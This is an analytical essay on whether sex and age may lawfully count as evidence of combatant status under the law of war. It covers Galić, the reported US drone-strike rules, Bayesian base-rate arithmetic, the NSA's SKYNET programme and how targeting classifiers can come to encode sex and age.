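The current dispute is whether sex and age may be one factor in identifying combatants or must be left out. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which resulted from a workshop with 15 experts, describes a split among specialists. Some think very general target profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person's status individually. Others stress that the law gives armed forces broad discretion in deciding how to recognise a target. No treaty rule expressly forbids using sex or age to identify combatants.

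### The Galić factors

The best authority for counting sex and age as evidence is paragraph 50 of the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). The judges wrote that "the clothing, activity, age, or sex of a person are among the factors" that may be considered in deciding whether someone is a civilian.

The judges had just noted that fighters are supposed to wear uniforms or a distinctive sign, and that a person's status can sometimes be hard to establish. In the next sentence they restated the doubt rule. So they allowed sex and age as evidence, but if doubt remains, the person must be considered a civilian.

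At Galić's trial, the prosecution had to show that the attackers knew, or should have known, that their victims in Sarajevo were civilians. If a sniper shot an elderly woman carrying water, her age and sex helped to prove this. Case Matrix Network, an online resource for war crimes lawyers, lists the victim's clothing, activity, age and sex as evidence of what the attacker knew. Another trial judgment in its collection adds whether the victim was carrying a weapon. Courts use the factors in both lists to help establish that a victim was protected.

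An attacker might want to use the same factors to remove protection, and the wording of paragraph 50 does not rule this out. If being a woman makes a person less likely to be a fighter, being a man must make a person more likely to be one. Suppose 1,000 adults live in a district, half of them women, and 40 of the men are fighters. An adult chosen at random has a 4% chance of being a fighter. That chance falls to zero if the person is known to be a woman and rises to 8% if the person is known to be a man.

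The legal effects are still very different. An attacker already has to assume that the person is a civilian, and learning that the person is a woman supports that assumption. Learning that the person is a man would have to overcome it, but a man with an 8% chance of being a fighter is still 92% likely to be a civilian.

Letting sex and age count only towards protection would be one way to respect both the arithmetic and the doubt rule. The attacker would first ask whether the person's conduct or role would justify attacking any adult. If not, the attacker would hold fire. If so, the person's apparent age or sex could still be a reason to hold fire, as when someone who seems to be carrying a rifle looks about nine and might be carrying a stick. This approach fits the judgment well, since the judges mentioned these factors while explaining how the law protects civilians, but they did not state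 such a limit.

It would also favour women, which has its own problems. Farrés Jiménez notes in *Embedding Gender in International Humanitarian Law* (Just Security, 2021) that the ICRC has revised its commentary on the Third Geneva Convention to drop the outdated idea that women are non-combatants by default. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, cited in *Sex and Drone Strikes*, found that people use sex as a shortcut for telling combatants from civilians even in wars where many of the fighters are women. In such wars, the shortcut protects some female fighters and exposes men who are not fighting to attack.

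At a criminal trial, sex and age can count against a victim in practice. The prosecution must rule out any reasonable belief that the victim was a combatant, which is harder when the victim was a 25-year-old man in ordinary clothes than when the victim was an elderly woman.

### The case for leaving sex and age out

*Sex and Drone Strikes* starts its legal argument from Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, which presumes that a person is a civilian if their status is in doubt. The paper argues that it is "legally untenable" for a man's sex to be enough to reverse that presumption. An attacker also could not claim that being male is so closely linked to being a militant that no doubt arises, because this would wrongly shift the burden of proof by requiring someone to show that a man was not a militant even though he was male.

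All of this is convincing, but it refutes only the view that sex alone is enough, which almost no one defends. The paper also objects to using sex as one component of a signature, and Article 50 gives that objection less support. If a man is burying a bomb and other evidence has already removed any real doubt, an analyst who also notes his sex has not reversed the presumption that he is a civilian. To exclude sex altogether, the paper has to rely on its moral objection and on human rights law.

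Farrés Jiménez makes a similar argument about the definition of a civilian. The law does not list gender as a sign that someone is a combatant, so being a military-aged male "cannot be a shortcut" to identifying one. She thinks attackers apply the legal requirements rigorously before targeting a woman but less strictly before targeting a young man, especially in certain places. This difference in treatment would be unlawful even if every attacker sincerely believed he was weighing several factors. But ruling out a "shortcut" leaves the same gap, because it does not rule out counting sex as additional evidence after an analyst has done all the other work.

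A complete ban would also need exceptions. If an air force is looking for a particular man of about 60, his sex and age are part of his description, and a crew that sees a teenage girl at the address should realise it has the wrong person. The attacker has established the man's role on other grounds, so using his description involves no assumption about men in general.

Armed forces may also need to consider sex and age to reduce harm. Farrés Jiménez cites a study of Syria between 2011 and 2016, in which shelling and aerial bombardment accounted for 75% of the civilian women killed in the violence but only 49% of the civilian men. A commander choosing between weapons could use such figures without judging who is a fighter. SIPRI goes further and argues that the duty to take precautions requires armed forces to take account of differences in gender, age, ethnicity and disability, so that all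 civilians receive equal protection. The ban should therefore apply only to using sex and age as evidence for treating someone as a fighter.

### Does the ban on adverse distinction cover attacks?

The law of war prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning unfavourable treatment based on race, colour, religion, sex, political opinion, birth or "any other similar criteria". Age is not on the usual list but may well count as a similar criterion. Dvaladze (2023), in *Unveiling claims of discrimination based on nationality*, treats adverse distinction as a synonym for discrimination in human rights law. He notes that the ban appears in all four Geneva Conventions and both 1977 Protocols, and that the ICRC has found support for it in customary law.

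The ban certainly protects people in a party's power, such as prisoners. A camp commandant may not feed prisoners of one religion and starve those of another. SIPRI says it is "unclear" whether the ban also governs the choice of targets. Some states and legal experts have expressly said that it does, but most states have not addressed the question.

The narrower reading rests mainly on where the rule appears in the treaties. In Additional Protocol I, the articles that SIPRI cites for it concern the wounded, relief supplies and people in the hands of the enemy. The rules on attacks are in separate articles, which contain no such clause. The ICRC's online casebook likewise explains the principle with prisoners of war, interned civilians, the wounded and others who can no longer fight. One can also object that targeting depends on unequal treatment, because armies are supposed to attack some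 people and spare others.

That last objection is weak. The law permits an attack on a fighter because he is a fighter, and a ban on discrimination by sex would not change that. The argument from the layout of the treaties is better, but it is much less persuasive for civil wars. Article 2 of Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on such wars, requires the parties to apply the whole treaty, including its ban on attacking civilians, without adverse distinction to everyone affected by the conflict. The treaty covers only some civil wars, and the United States has not ratified it, but the states that drafted it evidently accepted a non-discrimination rule that extended to attacks.

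The ICRC's casebook also states that everyone affected by armed conflict has a right to fundamental guarantees without discrimination. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, says that Dvaladze's *Equality and Non-Discrimination in Armed Conflict* shows in detail when the conduct of hostilities is discriminatory. The legal scholar Maya Brehm, whom Farrés Jiménez quotes, accepts that the law leaves room for "categorical targeting" but argues that non-discrimination still applies.

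Under the narrower reading, an army could not give captured civilians of one ethnic group smaller rations, but before capturing them it could check less carefully whether members of that group were civilians. That would be a strange result, and the broader reading fits the rule's purpose better. However, too few states have endorsed the broader reading for it to be settled law.

Even if this view is right, it may settle less than its supporters hope. Drawing on human rights law, SIPRI sets out four conditions that together make a distinction arbitrary and therefore unlawful. The treatment must be unfavourable, the person must be in a relevantly similar situation to someone treated better, the difference must be based on an identifiable characteristic such as gender or age, and it must lack an objective and reasonable justification.

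Suppose a drone crew sees two unknown adults, a man and a woman, sitting with an insurgent outside a house. The crew knows the same things about both but classes the man as a fighter and the woman as a civilian. The man's treatment is clearly unfavourable and based on sex. Their situations also look similar, unless one assumes he is more likely to be a fighter. The outcome then depends on whether the statistical link between men and fighting is a reasonable justification, which is what the two sides already disagreed about.

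Applying the ban would still help, because an army that uses a trait would have to justify it by showing that the trait is informative in that place and that better evidence was not available. SIPRI adds that, even without a rule on discrimination, an army's discretion does not cover an unreasonable criterion that produces foreseeable, systematic errors.

Human rights law also bans indirect discrimination, in which a uniform rule affects one group more than another. SIPRI's example is a prison that serves everyone identical meals regardless of religious dietary rules. The equivalent in targeting might be an instruction to attack anyone who carries a rifle in a region where most men carry one and few women do. Nearly all the civilians endangered by this instruction would be men, even though it applies to both sexes.

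Outside armed conflict, human rights law makes sex almost irrelevant to whether a killing is lawful. *Sex and Drone Strikes* explains that the authorities may use lethal force only if it is strictly necessary to save life and nothing less, such as capture, would work. They therefore may not lawfully kill a 25-year-old who threatens nobody, even if he is a militant. The paper also argues that using maleness to decide whom to kill rather than arrest is direct discrimination, and cites the equal protection guarantee in Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

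During armed conflict the covenant adds less. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing is arbitrary, so the test is again the rule of distinction. The United States has long denied that the covenant binds it outside its own territory, so it would reject the argument as applied to most of its drone strikes.

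### Less certainty for civilian men

The clearest reported case of a formal distinction by sex comes from the first Trump administration, which required "near certainty" that women and children would not be harmed but only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. When the Biden administration reviewed the principles for particular countries, officials found this exception in many of them, according to *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*, Gulf News' reprint of a May 2021 New York Times article.

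The government had just released the general rules, after the newspaper and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for them. The legible parts of the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) do not distinguish between men and women. They require near certainty that "noncombatants will not be injured or killed", but allow "variations" where necessary. An annex instructs agencies to list and justify any variations in their proposals for each campaign, but those proposals are not public.

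The released text therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the officials, but it shows how an unequal standard could have existed under a general rule that treated everyone alike. Nobody seems to have denied the report. A spokesperson for Biden's National Security Council declined to comment. Thomas Bossert, who had helped oversee the drafting under Trump, told the newspaper that he stood by the policies and that American values and the principles of the law of armed conflict had informed them.

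Bossert did not explain why men should get less protection, but a defence is possible. The 2017 rules describe US restraint as a policy that often exceeds what the law requires. If reasonable certainty already satisfies the law, then civilian men received all the protection they were owed, and giving women and children more did not necessarily wrong the men.

This defence depends on how much the law requires. *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*, published in Just Security, argues that away from active war zones, the law of war may itself require close to the certainty that US policy did. If so, the lower standard for men might have been below the legal minimum. The defence also fails if the ban on adverse distinction covers attacks, because a state that chooses to offer extra protection would still need a good reason to deny it to one sex.

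Suppose, for illustration, that near certainty means 95%, reasonable certainty means 80%, and analysts are 90% sure that a strike will not hurt any civilian. They must call it off if the person they are worried about is a woman, but may go ahead if that person is a man. About ten in every 100 strikes that go ahead on this basis will hurt a civilian man.

The most likely practical reason for the rule is that male bystanders' status is harder to judge. An unknown man beside a militant might be a bodyguard or a brother-in-law, and a commander who needed near certainty would often have to let the target go. But the lower standard therefore had most effect when a man's status was in doubt, and under Article 50 he should then have been considered a civilian.

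President Biden suspended the 2017 rules on his first day in office. According to Gulf News, officials then found that the question of whether the near-certainty standard should always protect adult men had become tied to other decisions, including how to strike targets in Afghanistan after US troops left. The White House's replacement rules, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2022), again require near certainty that non-combatants will not be harmed, and the readable parts set no lower standard for men. But the memorandum also allows "variances", and the earlier exception for men seems to have come from the same kind of provision.

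### Acting on statistics about a group

*Sex and Drone Strikes* accepts that men may be more likely than women to be militants, and even that most men in an area might be. It still says that targeting people by a characteristic they can't control is unacceptable, and compares the practice to racial profiling by the police. A civilian can leave his rifle at home or stay away from a training camp, but he can't change his sex or age. The paper holds that this objection would stand even if the method made few mistakes.

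Philosophers of law have debated a similar problem since the 1970s. In an example by L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid to get in. The organisers sue one spectator. They know nothing else about him, but he probably did not pay, since 501 people did not, and a civil claim is supposed to succeed if it is more likely true than not. Yet most people think it would be wrong to make him pay damages. The same evidence would be just as good against every other spectator, including the 499 who paid.

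Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the case lacks evidence with a suitable causal connection to what this particular person did. A witness who saw him climb the fence would supply it, because his climbing would have caused the witness's belief. Other philosophers ask whether the evidence would have been different if he had been innocent. The attendance figures would have been practically the same.

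Sex and age fail both tests. A man's sex and age are not results of his joining an armed group, and both would have been the same if he had stayed a farmer. A uniform passes because a soldier normally wears it as a result of joining. A recording of a man giving orders to fighters also passes. The white Corolla in Kabul was weak evidence for the same reason as sex, since Zemari Ahmadi would have been driving it whether or not anyone was planning an attack.

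Defenders of demographic evidence can reply that all targeting evidence is probabilistic. A man in uniform may be a deserter or an actor, and an informant may be lying. Even the witness at the rodeo is useful only because people who say they saw something usually did. An attacker who refused to act on generalisations could never act. Courts can also demand more of evidence, because they are deciding whether somebody should be punished or pay damages. The law of war, by contrast, allows a soldier to kill a sleeping conscript who has never fired a shot, because of the group the conscript belongs to.

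The reply is right about probability and punishment. But a conscript is a target because he actually belongs to the armed forces, while using a demographic proxy means guessing that a person belongs to them. A uniform and a birth date may both leave some doubt, but only the uniform is normally a result of joining an army.

It is harder to explain why sex should not be allowed to add a little to evidence that is already strong. Suppose an attacker requires 90% confidence before firing, and a man and a woman behave in the same way near a military position. Their conduct alone would make each of them 88% likely to be a fighter. If the attacker also considers sex, the probability might rise to 92% for the man and fall to 60% for the woman. The man is then killed and the woman spared because of their sex, even though it was only one factor among several.

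A supporter would answer that all useful evidence decides some cases, and that ignoring sex also does harm. If 92% is accurate, the attacker who spares the man will usually be sparing a fighter. And if sex is ignored, a different woman whose conduct takes her just over the threshold can be attacked even though her sex makes her much more likely to be a civilian. Letting sex count only towards protection would help her, but the attacker would still spare the man. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often sex would change a correct decision, and on how well attackers can estimate such numbers.

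Sex and age are much better evidence of combatant status when a state drafts all its young men. This could strengthen the case for using sex, but *Sex and Drone Strikes* argues that conscription is another example of the same moral problem, since it too imposes a role on men because of their sex. In practice, an attacker also seldom needs to guess, because conscripts in a state's army normally wear uniforms.

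### Boys, child fighters and the weight of a child's life

Unlike sex, age can be almost conclusive evidence when the person is a young child. A four-year-old is not a fighter, and no plausible intelligence could show otherwise. Age becomes much less informative as a person approaches 18. A boy of 16 is a child under most modern definitions, but he is also a military-aged male on Shoker's account of the term.

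Under the reported Trump rules, this overlap could determine how much protection he got, because analysts needed near certainty that he would be unharmed if they recognised him as a child, but only reasonable certainty if they took him for a man. Since judging age from a drone's video feed is almost impossible, the higher standard probably protected tall teenage boys least reliably.

Under the usual reading of the law, being a child does not make a fighter immune from attack. Soldiers may shoot back at a 15-year-old who is shooting at them, even if recruiting him was a crime. Some lawyers think attackers should show child fighters special restraint, for example by capturing them when possible. But youth is a poor reason to suspect anyone. An unknown boy near a group of fighters may be running errands for them or have followed an older brother, and the doubt rule protects him like anyone else.

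Provost and Wijenayake argue separately, in *Collateral kids* (2024), that incidental harm to a child must weigh more than harm to an adult under the rule of proportionality. They imagine an armed group's leader in an isolated house with seven other people. The mission commander then learns that six of the seven are children under ten, who have gathered for a birthday party. Most legal experts assume that this makes no difference to proportionality, because "a life is a life" and the treaty refers only to civilians.

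Their legal argument is that one should read the rule of proportionality together with the rest of the law of war, which gives children special protection. They add that armed forces already behave as if children counted for more. Some military manuals treat signs that children may be harmed as a "high risk" situation. A former Israeli military lawyer told them that in targeted killings there had been "a basic rule that you cannot kill children", though they note that practice changed with the war that began in October 2023. Children's deaths also provoke more anger than adults' deaths, which can harm the attacker's campaign.

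The evidence about practice is suggestive but thin. Provost and Wijenayake interviewed only ten people, all serving or retired military personnel, from Canada, the Netherlands, Israel, India and Sri Lanka. Members of the US, British, French and Australian forces were generally reluctant to discuss the subject. Armies might also spare children out of decency or concern for their reputation, without believing that the law requires it. Practice also varies: in a leaked video of a 2007 US helicopter attack in Baghdad that hit two young children, a crew member blames the adults for "bringing their kids into a battle".

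There is no agreed figure for the extra weight. Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli military, asked, "Does one child equal one dead grownup, or does he equal five grownups?" If each of the six children at the party counted as two adults, and the seventh person was an adult civilian, the expected harm would rise from seven to 13. That would protect everyone in the house if the commander's limit stayed the same. But if planners raised the limit from seven to 13 to allow for the new way of counting, adults would have less protection, because a strike that killed 13 adult civilians would become acceptable.

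Provost and Wijenayake's argument doesn't show that age is evidence of who is a fighter, because it concerns peaceful children whom everyone accepts as civilians. It also gives little support for valuing women's lives above men's. A child's claim to special care rests on immaturity and dependence, which adult women do not share, even though reports of civilian deaths often group "women and children" together.

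## How much does being a man of fighting age reveal?

The chance that a man of fighting age is a fighter depends on how much more common such men are among fighters than among civilians, and on the share of the population who are fighters. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest when stated in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4.

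odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of fighters who have a trait divided by the share of civilians who have it. If the trait is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1, and learning that a person has the trait doesn't change the odds that they are a fighter.

### An invented region

Suppose a region has 1,000,000 people, including 250,000 men of fighting age (all figures here are invented). Of its 10,000 fighters, 9,500 are men of fighting age and 500 are women, boys or older men. The base rate, meaning the share of fighters in the population, is therefore 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.

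Men of fighting age make up 95% of the fighters and about 24% of the civilians, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 3.9 gives about 1 to 25, or a 3.8% probability that a man of fighting age is a fighter. The counts give the same answer, since 9,500 of the 250,000 men are fighters. The other 240,500 men, or 96% of the total, are civilians.

This would hardly change if a larger share of fighters were men of fighting age. Even if all 10,000 fighters were, only 4% of such men would be fighters. A trait shared by a quarter of the population can at most quadruple the probability that a person is a fighter.

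The proxy is much better at showing who is not a fighter than who is. Among the 750,000 people who are not men of fighting age, one in 1,500 is a fighter. Being in this group cuts the odds that someone is a fighter by a factor of about 15, while being a man of fighting age raises those odds only about fourfold. This gives some practical support to counting sex and age only as reasons to protect someone.

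Defenders of the proxy could reply that drone crews watch suspicious places, not whole regions. Suppose one compound in the region houses 40 people, including ten men of fighting age, and five of those men are the only fighters there. A resident chosen at random has a 12.5% chance of being a fighter, and a man of fighting age has a 50% chance. Sex and age are clearly more useful here than in the region as a whole. But they raise the chance fourfold, while the intelligence about the compound raised it more than twelvefold, from 1% to 12.5%, and half the men of fighting age there are still civilians.

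### Adding a test of behaviour

Armed forces usually say they combine sex and age with other intelligence. Suppose analysts in the invented region also apply a behavioural test, but only to men of fighting age, and it flags 80% of the fighters among them. The test's false positive rate is the share of civilians it wrongly flags, and its precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters.

| Situation | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
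|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positive rate | 7,600 | 2,405 | 76% |
| 5% false positive rate | 7,600 | 12,025 | 39% |
| 1% false positive rate, a tenth as many fighters | 760 | About 2,490 | 23% |

Even when a test clears 95% of civilian men, about six in ten of the men it flags are civilians, because there are so many civilian men that the 5% wrongly flagged outnumber the fighters. The test is equally accurate in the first and last rows, and only the number of fighters differs. If an army keeps using the same test as its enemy shrinks, civilians will therefore make up a growing share of the men it flags.

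The same problem affects any kind of screening. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the number of false positives depends on a test's accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and the base rate.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, long before the drone campaign. The chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* warns about base rates with the example of a US pilot in the Vietnam War who reports an attack by a Cambodian jet. In tests, the pilot identifies jets correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the jets in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian jets and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones. Only 12 of the 29 reports of a Cambodian jet, or 41%, would therefore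 be right. Most people put the figure at 80%, Heuer explains, because they ignore the base rate.

A similar confusion can arise with software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists false positives among the dangers of systems that nominate targets, such as Israel's Lavender. A reported "error rate" for such a system could mean the share of civilians it flags (1% in the first row of the table) or the share of flagged people who are civilians (24%).

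All the civilians flagged in the invented region are men, because the analysts tested only men. If they had tested everyone at the same 1% false positive rate, they would have flagged 8,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so 45% of the people flagged would have been fighters. Testing only men raises this share to 76%, which is the best statistical argument for the proxy. It also does not increase the risk to any individual man, since the test flags 1% of civilian men either way.

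But an army that insists on 76% precision could also reach it without the proxy, by testing everyone with a better test, one with a false positive rate of about 0.25%. This would flag roughly 2,500 civilians, about as many as before, but only some 600 of them would be men of fighting age. The proxy lets the army use a cruder test, but all the civilians it wrongly flags are then men of fighting age.

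### Why signals cannot simply be multiplied

Analysts who have several signs that a person is a fighter can multiply the likelihood ratios together only if the signs are independent. This means that among fighters, and separately among civilians, having one sign makes a person no more likely to have another.

Suppose that in the invented region 95% of male fighters of fighting age carry rifles, 90% of civilian men of that age do too, and nobody else does. Across the whole population, about 90% of fighters and 22% of civilians carry one, so carrying a rifle has a likelihood ratio of 4.1 and looks slightly more informative than being a man of fighting age.

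An analyst who sees such a man with a rifle might multiply the two likelihood ratios, 3.9 and 4.1, to get 16. That would raise the odds that he is a fighter from 1:99 to about 1:6, a probability of 14%. The true figure is 4%, because 225,475 men carry rifles and only 9,025 of them are fighters. The analyst has counted nearly the same fact twice, since the rifle mostly shows that its owner is a man. Among men of fighting age, 95% of fighters and 90% of civilians carry rifles, so the rifle adds a likelihood ratio of only 1.06.

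The same double counting can happen with Heller's example of armed men in trucks in Yemen. If the men are also travelling together through insurgent territory, an analyst may seem to have four or five separate grounds for suspicion, though most of these grounds describe ordinary life for men in the area.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) describes the goal of information fusion, or combining different kinds of data, as "obtaining reliable indications from unreliable indicators". Several weak signs can add up to a strong case, but only to the extent that each adds new information. The council notes that the data are often so varied that a formal probability model is difficult to define. Analysts may then have no reliable way to tell how much the signs overlap.

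The behavioural test can go wrong in the same way, because a false positive rate is useful only for people like those the designers measured it on. Suppose they measured the 1% rate across all civilians, and every civilian the test flagged was a man of fighting age. The rate among civilian men of that age would then be 4.1%, and the precision among the men the test flagged would be 43% instead of 76%.

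### SKYNET

In its SKYNET programme, the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched Pakistani mobile phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked. The slides do not list sex or age among the signals, but they contain enough figures to apply the same arithmetic to a real system.

The analysts began with seven phone identifiers belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to know whether software could find other identifiers that "behave similarly" among about 55 million seen in Pakistan. The Intercept also published a second set of slides listing behaviour that interested the analysts, including travelling repeatedly between certain cities, travelling overnight, frequently changing SIM card or handset, and only receiving calls.

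To test the method, the analysts held back one courier identifier at a time, trained the software on the others, and checked whether it could find the one they had held back. They compared the couriers with 100,000 random identifiers, which they assumed did not belong to targets.

Their simplest method scored each identifier by its similarity to the average courier. According to the ACLU's online copy of the slides, this method wrongly flagged 20% of the random identifiers at a setting that missed half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut the false alarm rate to 0.18% at the same miss rate. Adding phone identifiers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" cut the rate further, to 0.008%.

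Catching half the couriers with a false alarm rate of 0.008% gives a likelihood ratio of 6,250, compared with 3.9 for being a man of fighting age in the invented region. But 0.008% of 55 million is still 4,400 false alarms, and 0.18% is 99,000.

Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) write in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* that up to 99,000 Pakistanis may have been wrongly labelled as terrorists. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* give the same number. It is best read as an upper figure because it comes from the weaker version of the random forest. It also counts phone identifiers rather than people, and one person may have several.

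The slides do not include the number of couriers in Pakistan, so the precision is unknown. It can be calculated for different assumed numbers, with half the couriers missed in each case.

| Assumed courier identifiers among 55 million | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 | 4% | 50% |

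Even the better version would need 8,800 courier identifiers in the data for half its flags to be correct. That seems far too many for a small circle of leaders in hiding.

The error rates are also uncertain. The miss rate is based on only seven identifiers, so one more or one fewer miss would change it by 14 percentage points. The 0.008% false alarm rate corresponds to eight of the 100,000 random identifiers. The slides describe how the analysts kept the couriers out of the training data, but do not mention doing the same for the random identifiers. If the software was trained on those, it would probably produce more false alarms on new ones.

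The analysts were also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring identifiers were already under surveillance, when a random selection would have included fewer than one. This suggests that the software was finding people who interested the NSA, though not necessarily couriers. The Intercept (2015) reports that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency.

Among the identifiers tracked to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his work required him to travel and contact militants. A slide listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. He was already on a terrorism watch list, so he was apparently under suspicion before the software scored him.

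Hosni and Vulpiani point out that Zaidan was "linked" to al-Qaeda in that he knew its leaders, but that "linked" can also mean working for its goals. Phone records are unlikely to show the difference. More data of the same kind would not help much, because a reporter who regularly meets militants travels and makes calls somewhat like a courier.

### Did SKYNET choose people to kill?

In early 2016 the technology site Ars Technica linked SKYNET's errors to drone deaths in Pakistan. Its article, which Hosni and Vulpiani quote, opened with a remark by Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA: "we kill people based on metadata." Metadata are records of where a phone has been and whom it has contacted, not of what anyone said.

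Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* summarises the dispute that followed. The data scientist Patrick Ball sharply criticised the NSA's method. Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether the government had used the output to choose targets at all. According to the article, SKYNET is unlikely to have selected targets alone, and metadata analysis was more likely one of several sources.

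The slides support that view. One calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and set priorities, and the courier model was only one of several tools. Flags also cannot have led automatically to strikes, because the highest outside estimate for all drone deaths in Pakistan from 2004 to 2018 is about 4,000, fewer than the 4,400 false alarms from the better version. A courier may also be more useful alive. The CIA found bin Laden's hiding place partly by tracking a courier's phone.

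SKYNET may still have contributed to a strike. The Intercept notes that other leaked documents describe drone targets whom the government identified partly through metadata and phone tracking. The NSA declined to answer questions about how it used SKYNET's results. According to Popular Science, nobody outside the agency knows whether it later improved the method or abandoned it. The public evidence shows that the software produced leads, but not what happened to the people it identified.

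A low-precision test can still be a good way to decide whom to investigate. The National Research Council describes data mining as a way to rank people for further attention, with human experts checking each case before anyone acts. *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* likewise answers critics by proposing designs that differ from the ones the critics assume.

Suppose there were 1,000 courier identifiers and SKYNET flagged 500 of them along with 4,400 others. If a second check kept 80% of those couriers and 5% of the others, 400 couriers and 220 others would remain, raising the share of couriers from 10% to 65%. But the second check has to use new evidence, since an analyst who looked at the same phone records could suspect Zaidan because of the same travels that led the software to flag him.

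The NSA trained its software to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders, and such a courier may have no combat role. Even a correct match would therefore not establish that someone was a fighter, and the software's error rates don't measure how many couriers were lawful targets.

### How precise is precise enough?

The definition of a fighter affects the result in the invented region too. Suppose an army adopts a broader test of membership, which doubles the number of people it counts as fighters to 20,000, and 95% of them are again men of fighting age. If the behavioural test still catches 80% of the fighters among the men and flags 1% of the civilians, its precision rises from 76% to 87%. Nobody's behaviour has changed, but the army now counts some people as fighters whom it previously counted as civilians.

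Bayes' rule also gives the accuracy a test needs to meet a given standard of certainty. If an attacker had to be 90% sure, the behavioural test could flag at most about 840 civilian men, a false positive rate of 0.35%. With a tenth as many fighters, the rate would have to be about 0.03%. If the standard were "more likely than not", the test with a 1% false positive rate would meet it with 10,000 fighters but not with 1,000. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which standard is right, and lawyers have not agreed on a number.

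## How can a classifier come to encode sex, age and custom?

A classifier is software that sorts cases into categories, such as possible fighters and everyone else. Developers give a modern classifier records of people whom somebody has already labelled, and it learns which traits go with which label. It then gives each new person a score, and the user flags everyone who scores above a chosen cut-off.

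A classifier can apply a rule about men of fighting age even if nobody wrote one, because sex and age can also enter through the choice of people to score, the labels, the data or the cut-off. Armies publish very little about how they build these systems, though a few details are public. Most accounts of how this happens in targeting are therefore inferred from how machine learning works in general.

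### Inputs and candidate lists

A classifier encodes sex or age most directly when its data include a field for it. For example, a program might give a person 30 points for visiting a house that insurgents use, 10 for being male and 10 for being aged 16 to 45, and flag anyone with at least 45 points. It would flag a 25-year-old man who visited the house, but not the twin sister who went with him. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper for SIPRI, warn against using age, gender or race as a proxy for combatant status, but they do not name a system that does so.

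An army can also select by sex without using it in the score, by scoring only men. If everyone on the candidate list is male, the software can learn nothing from sex, and an auditor who inspects its calculations will correctly report that sex plays no part in them. But everyone the software flags will be a man, including every civilian it flags by mistake.

A target list can end up largely male without a deliberate filter for sex. The Jerusalem Post reported a conference talk in which Colonel Yoav, who commanded data science and AI in Israel's signals intelligence unit, described how the unit found Hamas targets in the May 2021 war. He said that it took "original subgroups", worked out their close circle of personal connections, calculated relevant features and ranked the results. If the subgroups consisted of male fighters, and men in Gaza mostly call and meet other men, the candidates would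 be largely male before any ranking began. Yoav did not mention sex, so the point about male candidates is an inference.

### Labels from earlier strikes

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, whether or not they are correct. Suppose past strikes killed 120 men and 80 women and children, and 40 of the men were fighters. If the army presumed that every man was a fighter, its records list all 120 men as fighters and everyone else as civilians. A classifier trained on those records can predict every label from sex and age alone. Developers who test it against the same records will find that it is 100% accurate, although it is wrong about 80 of the men.

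The Haymaker slides and the account of the source who leaked them are evidence that US forces labelled the dead in much this way. No public evidence shows that anyone has trained a targeting system on those records.

Accurate records can mislead as well. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a data set that correctly lists the terrorist cells an army has attacked in a region. If the army watched some places or groups more closely than others, it will have found and attacked more cells in those places or groups, and software trained on the data will learn that pattern as though it showed where the cells are.

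### Traits that give away sex and age

Deleting the sex and age fields from a dataset does not remove that information if it can be inferred from other data. In a 2017 study in EPJ Data Science, Eaman Jahani and colleagues extracted more than 1,400 features from phone records, which list calls and messages but not their content. They trained standard algorithms on 10,000 users and predicted the sex of more than half a million people in two countries. The predictions were correct for 74.3% to 88.4% of people in a developed country and 74.5% to 79.7% in a developing one. They found that the method could also help predict age.

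Most phones in developing countries are prepaid, so operators often do not know who owns them. Predictions of the owners' sex were meant to help, for example by letting aid agencies find vulnerable groups. Their accuracy is less impressive than it looks if most phone owners are men. If 70% are men, someone who guessed "man" every time would be right 70% of the time.

Targeting software could encode sex without predicting it as a separate step. If nearly all the known fighters in its training data are men, any calling pattern typical of men will also be more common among fighters than in the general population, so the software will raise the score of people who show it. If the pattern indicated sex with 80% accuracy for both sexes, 400 out of 500 men would show it, and so would 100 out of 500 women. Some of those women might be sharing a phone with a husband or brother.

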